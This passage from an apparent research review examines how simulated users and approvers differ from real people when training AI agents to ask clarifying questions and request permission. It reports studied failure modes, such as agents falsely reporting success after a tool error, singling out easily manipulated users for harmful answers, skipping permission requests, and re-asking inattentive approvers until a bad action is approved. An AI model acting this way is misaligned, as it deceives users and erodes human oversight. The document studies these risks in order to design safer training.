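In an example constructed by Bao and colleagues, the agent in three rollouts knows the area, the food and the party size but not the day. In two rollouts, it asks for the day and eventually books a table. In the third, it tries to book without the day and fails. Ordinary GRPO gives that turn an advantage of −1. STAGPO lowers it to −2.09 because the other two rollouts did better from the same situation.

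The results on ToolWOZ, for a 2-billion-parameter model and users with missing sentences, show how much the two parts depend on each other:

| Method | Success without demonstrations | Success with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| GRPO with written notes | Not tested | 60.1% |
| STAGPO | 67.1% | 76.8% |

The demonstrations were 33 of the model's own successful dialogues. They made GRPO worse here, though a 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with them. They helped STAGPO, apparently by making the notes from different rollouts match more often. During training, the share of turns that were grouped rose from 30% to 48% with demonstrations and fell from 24% to 19% without them. Writing the notes did not help unless the software also used them for grouping.

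STAGPO also led with the larger model on ToolWOZ, at 81.5% against 74.8% for GRPO. On τ²-bench, it led the best alternative for that model by one point, which is within the noise. It asked more questions than the other methods but needed fewer user replies per dialogue, so it seems to have asked them at better points.

These gains may not carry over to permission requests, because STAGPO still takes its signal from the task reward. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that this reward does not measure whether the agent confirms before acting. In the branch example, a rollout that deletes the server's branches without asking finishes one turn sooner than one that requests permission first. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the request would lower the return by 5%, and comparing matching turns would train the agent to skip it. Finer grouping could help only if the reward penalized the unauthorized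 deletion.

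## How far simulated approvers match real people

Most experiments that train agents to ask questions use a language model in place of the user. What the agent learns will carry over to real users only if the model behaves enough like them. Researchers have compared simulated and real people in customer service, planning and phone permissions, though only some of this work concerns approval. They found differences large enough to affect training.

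### Simulated customers and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 real people. Three people played the customer in each of the 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, completing up to 77.8%. These models made its job easier by volunteering details, staying polite and rarely getting angry. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

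The agent did worse with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or characters than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions, so these simulators were harder to work with but not more realistic. On an overall similarity index from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. When GPT-5-mini's prompt described the differences between simulators and people, its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

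Simulated users also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by more than half the length of the rating scale. τ-bench's automatic score also differed from people's opinions, as people considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes. Some of them may have missed a wrong change the agent made because they could not see the database. An approver is in a similar position when a prompt omits what a command will do.

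An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between testing two versions of an agent could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

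People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The simulation underestimated the agent's success rate with US participants on the hardest tasks (0% in simulation, 30.8% with people) and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones (60% in simulation, 39.0% with people).

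Part of the error on the hardest tasks is probably a selection effect, because an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes completes. The overall averages also understate the error. The six levels average 50% in simulation and US participants averaged 45.2%, a gap of 4.8 points, but within each level the two rates differed by about 15 points on average.

The simulator also represented some people better than others. Its average error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, at 39.4% against 50.6%. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

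Simulated users differ from people in some ways even when there is no transaction to complete. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 planning conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. People tended to work through a problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once. The two groups also differed in how well they noticed made-up information, a skill an approver needs. However, the people talked to assistants from several companies and the simulated users only to GPT models, which may explain part of the difference.

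### The nearest evidence on approval

No published study appears to test whether a simulated approver reproduces people's decisions about an agent's risky actions. In Anthropic's study with planted commands, the testers and the classifier gave the same answer only 23% of the time, but the classifier is meant to catch dangerous commands, including those people miss, rather than imitate people's decisions.

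The closest study of simulated approval, *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), is about planning. In 79 sessions, 19 people played the operator of a business such as a delivery service. Each operator knew facts missing from the company's records, for example that one driver had to be back by 10:00. The operators answered the agent's questions and accepted or rejected its plans.

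When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact the agent needed. A language model with a simple prompt left out that fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. An agent trained with that model would get a useful explanation with nearly every refusal and little practice dealing with a plain "no".

Tang and colleagues then built a simulator called CalOp from the human sessions. For each reply, ordinary code chooses a reaction, such as accepting, rejecting or hinting, at the rates measured in people. A language model then selects the relevant facts and writes the message. CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of cases. Across 11 measures, its replies differed from people's about half as much as the simple simulator's did.

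More realistic replies did not clearly produce more realistic outcomes. The agent's final plan was optimal in 81.5% of tasks with people, 83.3% with the simple simulator and 77.3% with CalOp, all with wide and overlapping margins of error. The study also could not measure how often people miss a bad plan, because the software showed them whether each plan would work. But CalOp's design would suit a simulated approver. Code could set how often it approves bad requests and how that rate changes over a session, and a language model would only write the replies.

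*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with 307 people, who made 14,682 decisions about whether to let phone apps use their location, camera, contacts and similar data. The models judged the same requests and matched the majority's decision on 75% to 86% of them. The study also compared two of the models with individuals. These two matched a person's own decisions about 67% of the time, or about 70% when they could read a short statement of that person's privacy preferences. For one of them, agreement ranged from 22% to 100% depending on the person.

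When the personalized models disagreed with a person, they were usually stricter. GPT-4o refused something the person had allowed in 19.2% of decisions and allowed something the person had refused in 10.4%. A model that is too cooperative when it simulates a customer, as in the customer service results, may still be too strict as an approver, so developers cannot infer one behavior from the other.

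Groschupp and colleagues also found that agreement with people is a poor standard for judging simulated approvers. Six of the requests clearly went beyond what the app needed. People refused these 55% of the time, and a majority refused four of the six. GPT-5 refused all six, so it matched the majority on only four. Grok 3 made worse decisions, refusing only three, but matched the majority on five.

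People did not always stand by their decisions. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of the model's decisions with its reasons. Participants sided with the model 60% of the time when they had allowed a request and the model had refused it, but only 27% of the time when they had refused and the model had allowed. A person's first answer may therefore differ from what they want after learning more, although the model's explanation may also have persuaded some of them wrongly.

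### How agents exploit a simulator's weaknesses

An agent trained against a simulator can learn to exploit the ways the simulator differs from people. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask clarification questions on τ-bench. As in CIGAsk, the reward measured how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct goal. They point out that if the simulated user reveals the goal even when asked a generic question, the model can collect the reward without learning to ask anything useful.

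They therefore trained with a strict simulated user, which reveals task information only in response to specific, relevant questions. The trained model asked a question 1.3 times per task, down from 4.2 before training, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. The main experiments compare different rewards, not different simulators, so they do not show how much the strictness contributed.

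A cooperative approver with access to the hidden record would create the same problem for permission requests. It might answer a vague request to clean up the server with "Yes, delete `login-fix` and `old-api`, but keep `search-v1`", and the agent would get an exact authorization without checking any of the branches. A strict approver would refuse until the agent named the branches, though real users will sometimes answer a vague request helpfully.

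Rewarding approval directly is even riskier. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the booking tool returned an error, but the model learned to report success anyway because the simulated user could not see the error and responded positively when told the booking had gone through.

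Some simulated users also rewarded harmful answers. Even when only 2% of users did this, the models learned to recognize them and gave harmful answers only to them, so the average conversation would hardly have revealed the problem. Mixing in safety training improved the models' scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behavior. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler versions of the same behavior.

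The users in these experiments were language models, so the results show what a model can learn when some feedback is exploitable, not how often real users give such feedback. In permission training, the equivalent of the susceptible users would be approvers who do not read requests. An agent that could recognize them from the conversation might save its most doubtful requests for them. Developers could test for this by giving the agent the same tasks with careful and careless approvers and comparing its requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes a related check for real use, which tracks whether an agent's writing style changes as its user shows signs of fatigue.

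An agent can also exploit an approver's random mistakes by asking again. Suppose a simulated approver catches 90% of bad requests and makes each decision independently. After ten attempts at the same bad request, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested repeated requests against a simulated approver that makes human-like errors. Without limits on the number of requests, one was always approved eventually. With limits, one was approved 45% to 60% of the time in most designs. Keeping the approver's answer the same when the agent repeats a request would remove the advantage of asking again. It may also be more realistic, since a person who has just refused a request will probably recognize it.

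### Simulators built from human data

One way to reduce these problems is to train the simulator on what people do. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this produces better assistants. They trained copies of a small assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of real conversations.

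A group of 283 people then compared the assistants. The one trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. Using a larger model as the simulator produced a better assistant only when the simulator was fine-tuned.

This is the best evidence that a more realistic simulator helps with real people, but it may not apply fully to coding agents. On a separate benchmark, the two training methods differed most in creative writing and role play, and did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Deciding when to ask for permission depends more on the user than most coding questions do, but nobody has tested whether a more realistic simulator improves those decisions in the same way.

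Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, went further and built a simulator specifically for training agents. They started with Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters and trained them in three stages:

1. **Imitating users.** The model reads real conversations with assistants and learns to predict the user's next message.
2. **Learning the reasons.** It trains on conversations in which users also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's reply. The simulator learns to write a private thought before each message, and the agent never sees these thoughts.
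3. **Practicing difficult behavior.** It trains by reinforcement learning on many simulation tasks. One of them covers 13 behaviors found in real conversations, such as changing the requirements partway through or not answering a clarification question properly.

In the task with the 13 behaviors, the simulator plays a customer talking to a support agent. It earns reward for showing the chosen behavior at a suitable moment, sounding natural and staying consistent with the facts of the case. It loses reward if it describes the behavior instead of acting it out. Without this rule, a simulator told to be impatient might say it was impatient.

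The 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0 out of 100 on a test of how closely simulated conversations match real ones. The smaller version scored 89.7, and Claude Opus 5, the best existing model in the comparison, scored 80.6. Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on τ-bench 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading general-purpose models played the customers, and 63.6% of the time when people did. With simulators trained for the purpose, the success rate came within 10.3 points of the rate with people. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the figure comes from their data, part of the gap may be due to GPT-5.5 being a stronger agent rather than to simulated customers being easier.

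Phan and colleagues then froze the MIMESIS simulator and trained an agent with it. They tested the agent with nine other simulated users not used in training. It averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and scored higher with all nine.

Using the simulator's private thoughts in training added another 1.6 points. After each conversation, a coaching model read these thoughts and wrote a short note on how the agent could have responded better. Training then gave more weight to the parts of the agent's reply that fitted the note. The finished agent works without the notes.

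The agent's nine test users were all language models, so the experiment shows only that its skills carry over between simulators. Suh and colleagues found that testing an assistant on unfamiliar simulators predicted fairly well how it would do with people. But none of the scores for MIMESIS is a catch rate, and a simulator can sound like a hurried programmer while reading every command more carefully than a hurried programmer would.

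The second stage of MIMESIS suggests a way to identify the habitual approvals that Salerno and colleagues warn about. If users briefly reported why they approved a sample of requests, a simulator could learn to distinguish "I checked the branches" from "I was in a hurry". Without those reasons, a log would record both approvals as "yes".

### What to check before using a simulated approver

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long human approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice planted errors. Developers could put the same requests to a simulated approver and to people, and compare the results on seven measures:

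| Measure | How to test it | What a mismatch could teach the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Use the same mix of requests for both | To expect refusals too often or too rarely |
| Catch rate | Plant bad requests, and block the action whatever the answer | That bad requests always fail, or always succeed |
| False refusals | Include requests that the user has clearly authorized | To avoid acceptable actions |
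| Decline over a session | Plant bad requests at random points, early and late | To rely on an approver who never gets tired |
| Delay | Record response times and requests that get no answer | To expect an immediate reply |
| Sensitivity to wording | Describe the same action in several ways | To use phrases that work only on the simulator |
| Differences between people | Give the same requests to many people | To follow one person's standards |

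A single overall score can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them bad. People approve 97% of all the requests, as Claude Code's users do, and catch 13.6% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did. Three simple approvers would compare with them as follows:

| Simulated approver | Approval rate | Same answer as people | Bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100% | 97.0% | 0 of 100 |
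| Says yes at random 97% of the time | 97% | 94.2% | About 3 of 100 |
| Makes no mistakes | 99% | 96.3% | 100 of 100 |

The approver that always says yes comes within three points of people's approval rate and agrees with them more often than the other two, but it catches none of the requests it should refuse. The random approver matches people's approval rate exactly and catches almost none of them. Developers therefore need to measure catch rate and false refusals separately.

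Measuring a low catch rate takes many planted requests. A developer would need about 500 to estimate a rate of 13.6% to within three percentage points. The test would also need about 500 people if each person sees only one planted request, so that they aren't put on guard. Testing whether the rate falls over a session or differs between prompts would take more requests.

Researchers have begun to simulate approver fatigue but have not measured it in the people their models represent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less careful with each request, and describes its results as modeling, not a human study. *Approve What, Exactly?* uses an assumed fatigue curve to compare policies for when an agent should ask permission. The ranking of the policies changes with the curve, so a developer who guesses the curve could choose the wrong policy.

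Simulated approvers also need to reproduce the differences between people. If people catch 90% of bad requests on average, each person might miss one in ten, or nine people in ten might catch them all while the tenth approves everything without reading it. In the first case, an agent might get a bad request approved by asking the same person again. In the second, it would have to ask the careless person.

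People also differ more on some questions than on others. The participants in the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues split almost evenly on sharing account credentials, but nearly all agreed about their music listening history. A single simulated approver could match nearly everyone on listening history but would be wrong about roughly half of the participants on credentials.

Patience is hard to simulate for a similar reason. Pranav M R and colleagues simulated it with a random limit on the number of answers, but their human participants seemed to stop when they felt they had said enough. An approver's patience may also depend on whether the requests seem worth answering.

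### A realistic approver or an ideal one

A simulated approver that passes all of these checks can still train the agent to make bad requests. If it accurately copies an inattentive person, it will approve most bad requests. If the environment treats each approval as authorization and rewards the completed action, the agent will learn that bad requests usually work. A more accurate copy will make the agent better at exploiting the person's inattention.

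An ideal approver avoids this by refusing every bad request, but training with one doesn't reflect deployment, because the agent can propose anything and the approver will catch its mistakes. If the agent makes 100 bad requests during training, an ideal approver stops them all, so no harm occurs and the final state of the environment shows no problem. People who catch 13.6% of such requests would let about 86 of the actions go ahead.

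An ideal approver that reads the hidden record also gives the agent no reason to explain its requests well. The record shows that a colleague still needs `search-v1` even if the agent doesn't mention it, whereas a real user may see only the request.

A realistic approver has an advantage here if the environment penalizes the harm itself. An agent that loses reward for destroying a colleague's work, even with approval, has a reason to check the branches before it asks. But it may also learn not to ask, because approval so rarely prevents the penalty. To keep the agent asking, the environment would have to reward the request separately.

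Training an agent with an ideal approver and testing it with a realistic one would show how much it relies on its approver, but would not teach it to rely on the approver less. Developers could instead mix the two during training, but if the reward still depended on approval, the agent would have an incentive to work out which kind of approver it was dealing with, as the models did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

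### Separating the answer from the score

Another proposal is to use separate programs to answer requests and to grade them. The approver is realistic, so the agent encounters missed details, delays and unexplained refusals. The grader, which can see the tool results and the hidden record, decides how much reward the request deserves. The agent never sees the grader's verdict while it is working.

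Consider a version of the branch example in which the agent finds that a colleague added work to `search-v1` yesterday. The checker awards a third of a point for each of the three branches that the agent deletes with approval. The inattentive approver catches the bad request 13.6% of the time, whether or not the agent mentions the new work. After a refusal, the agent asks again for the other two branches and gets approval. The grader subtracts 0.5 if a request leaves out the colleague's work:

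| What the agent requests | Inattentive approver alone | Ideal approver alone | Inattentive approver with grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three branches, without mentioning the new work | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| All three branches, mentioning the new work | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Only the two old branches | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With the inattentive approver alone, leaving out the new work doesn't reduce the reward, and requesting all three branches gets the highest reward. With the ideal approver, every request gets the same reward. The grader makes the incomplete request the worst choice if its penalty is larger than about 0.29.

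The second row shows that the grader has to judge the result separately from the request. The agent tells the truth, the user approves without reading the request, and the agent earns 0.95 for deleting a colleague's new work. To prevent this, the checker must also stop awarding points for `search-v1`. Both requests for all three branches would then earn less, and the honest one would earn the same as a request for only the two old branches.

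The experiment by Suh and colleagues offers some indirect support for pairing a realistic approver with a separate grader. Their simulated user wrote the messages, while separate judge models that could read the user's hidden goal gave the reward. The realistic simulator produced the better assistant. But the judges were the same for every simulator, so the experiment doesn't show what the judges contributed. They also scored the quality of replies, not authorization. No published experiment appears to have tested this arrangement on permission requests.

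Under the proposal, the grader will also penalize the agent for following a legitimate instruction if the grader's hidden record forbids something the user knowingly approves. A better standard might be what the user would decide after seeing all the relevant facts. Developers could collect such decisions by showing people the consequences of a request and asking again, much as Groschupp and colleagues did with phone permissions. The explanations would have to be neutral, or they could steer people toward the answer the developer expects.

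The agent may also learn to exploit the grader. The filtering model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues sometimes encouraged subtler misbehavior, and a grader that reads the agent's explanations could have the same weakness. A safer grader would compare the request with the environment's records, for example by checking whether the agent had opened the commit history and left something important out of its request.

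Testing the grader against people's opinions would not be enough either. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for auditing automatic judges, distinguishes matching people's satisfaction from matching actual success. People may be satisfied with an agent that failed, so a judge can match their satisfaction and still be wrong about success. A grader for permission requests would therefore need test cases with known effects, including harmful actions that most people approved.

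The final test still has to involve people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. To test permission requests, developers could give the same tasks to agents trained with a realistic simulated approver, an ideal one, or a realistic one plus a grader. They would count the bad requests each agent makes and measure the share that people approve, with the software blocking the actions before they do any damage.
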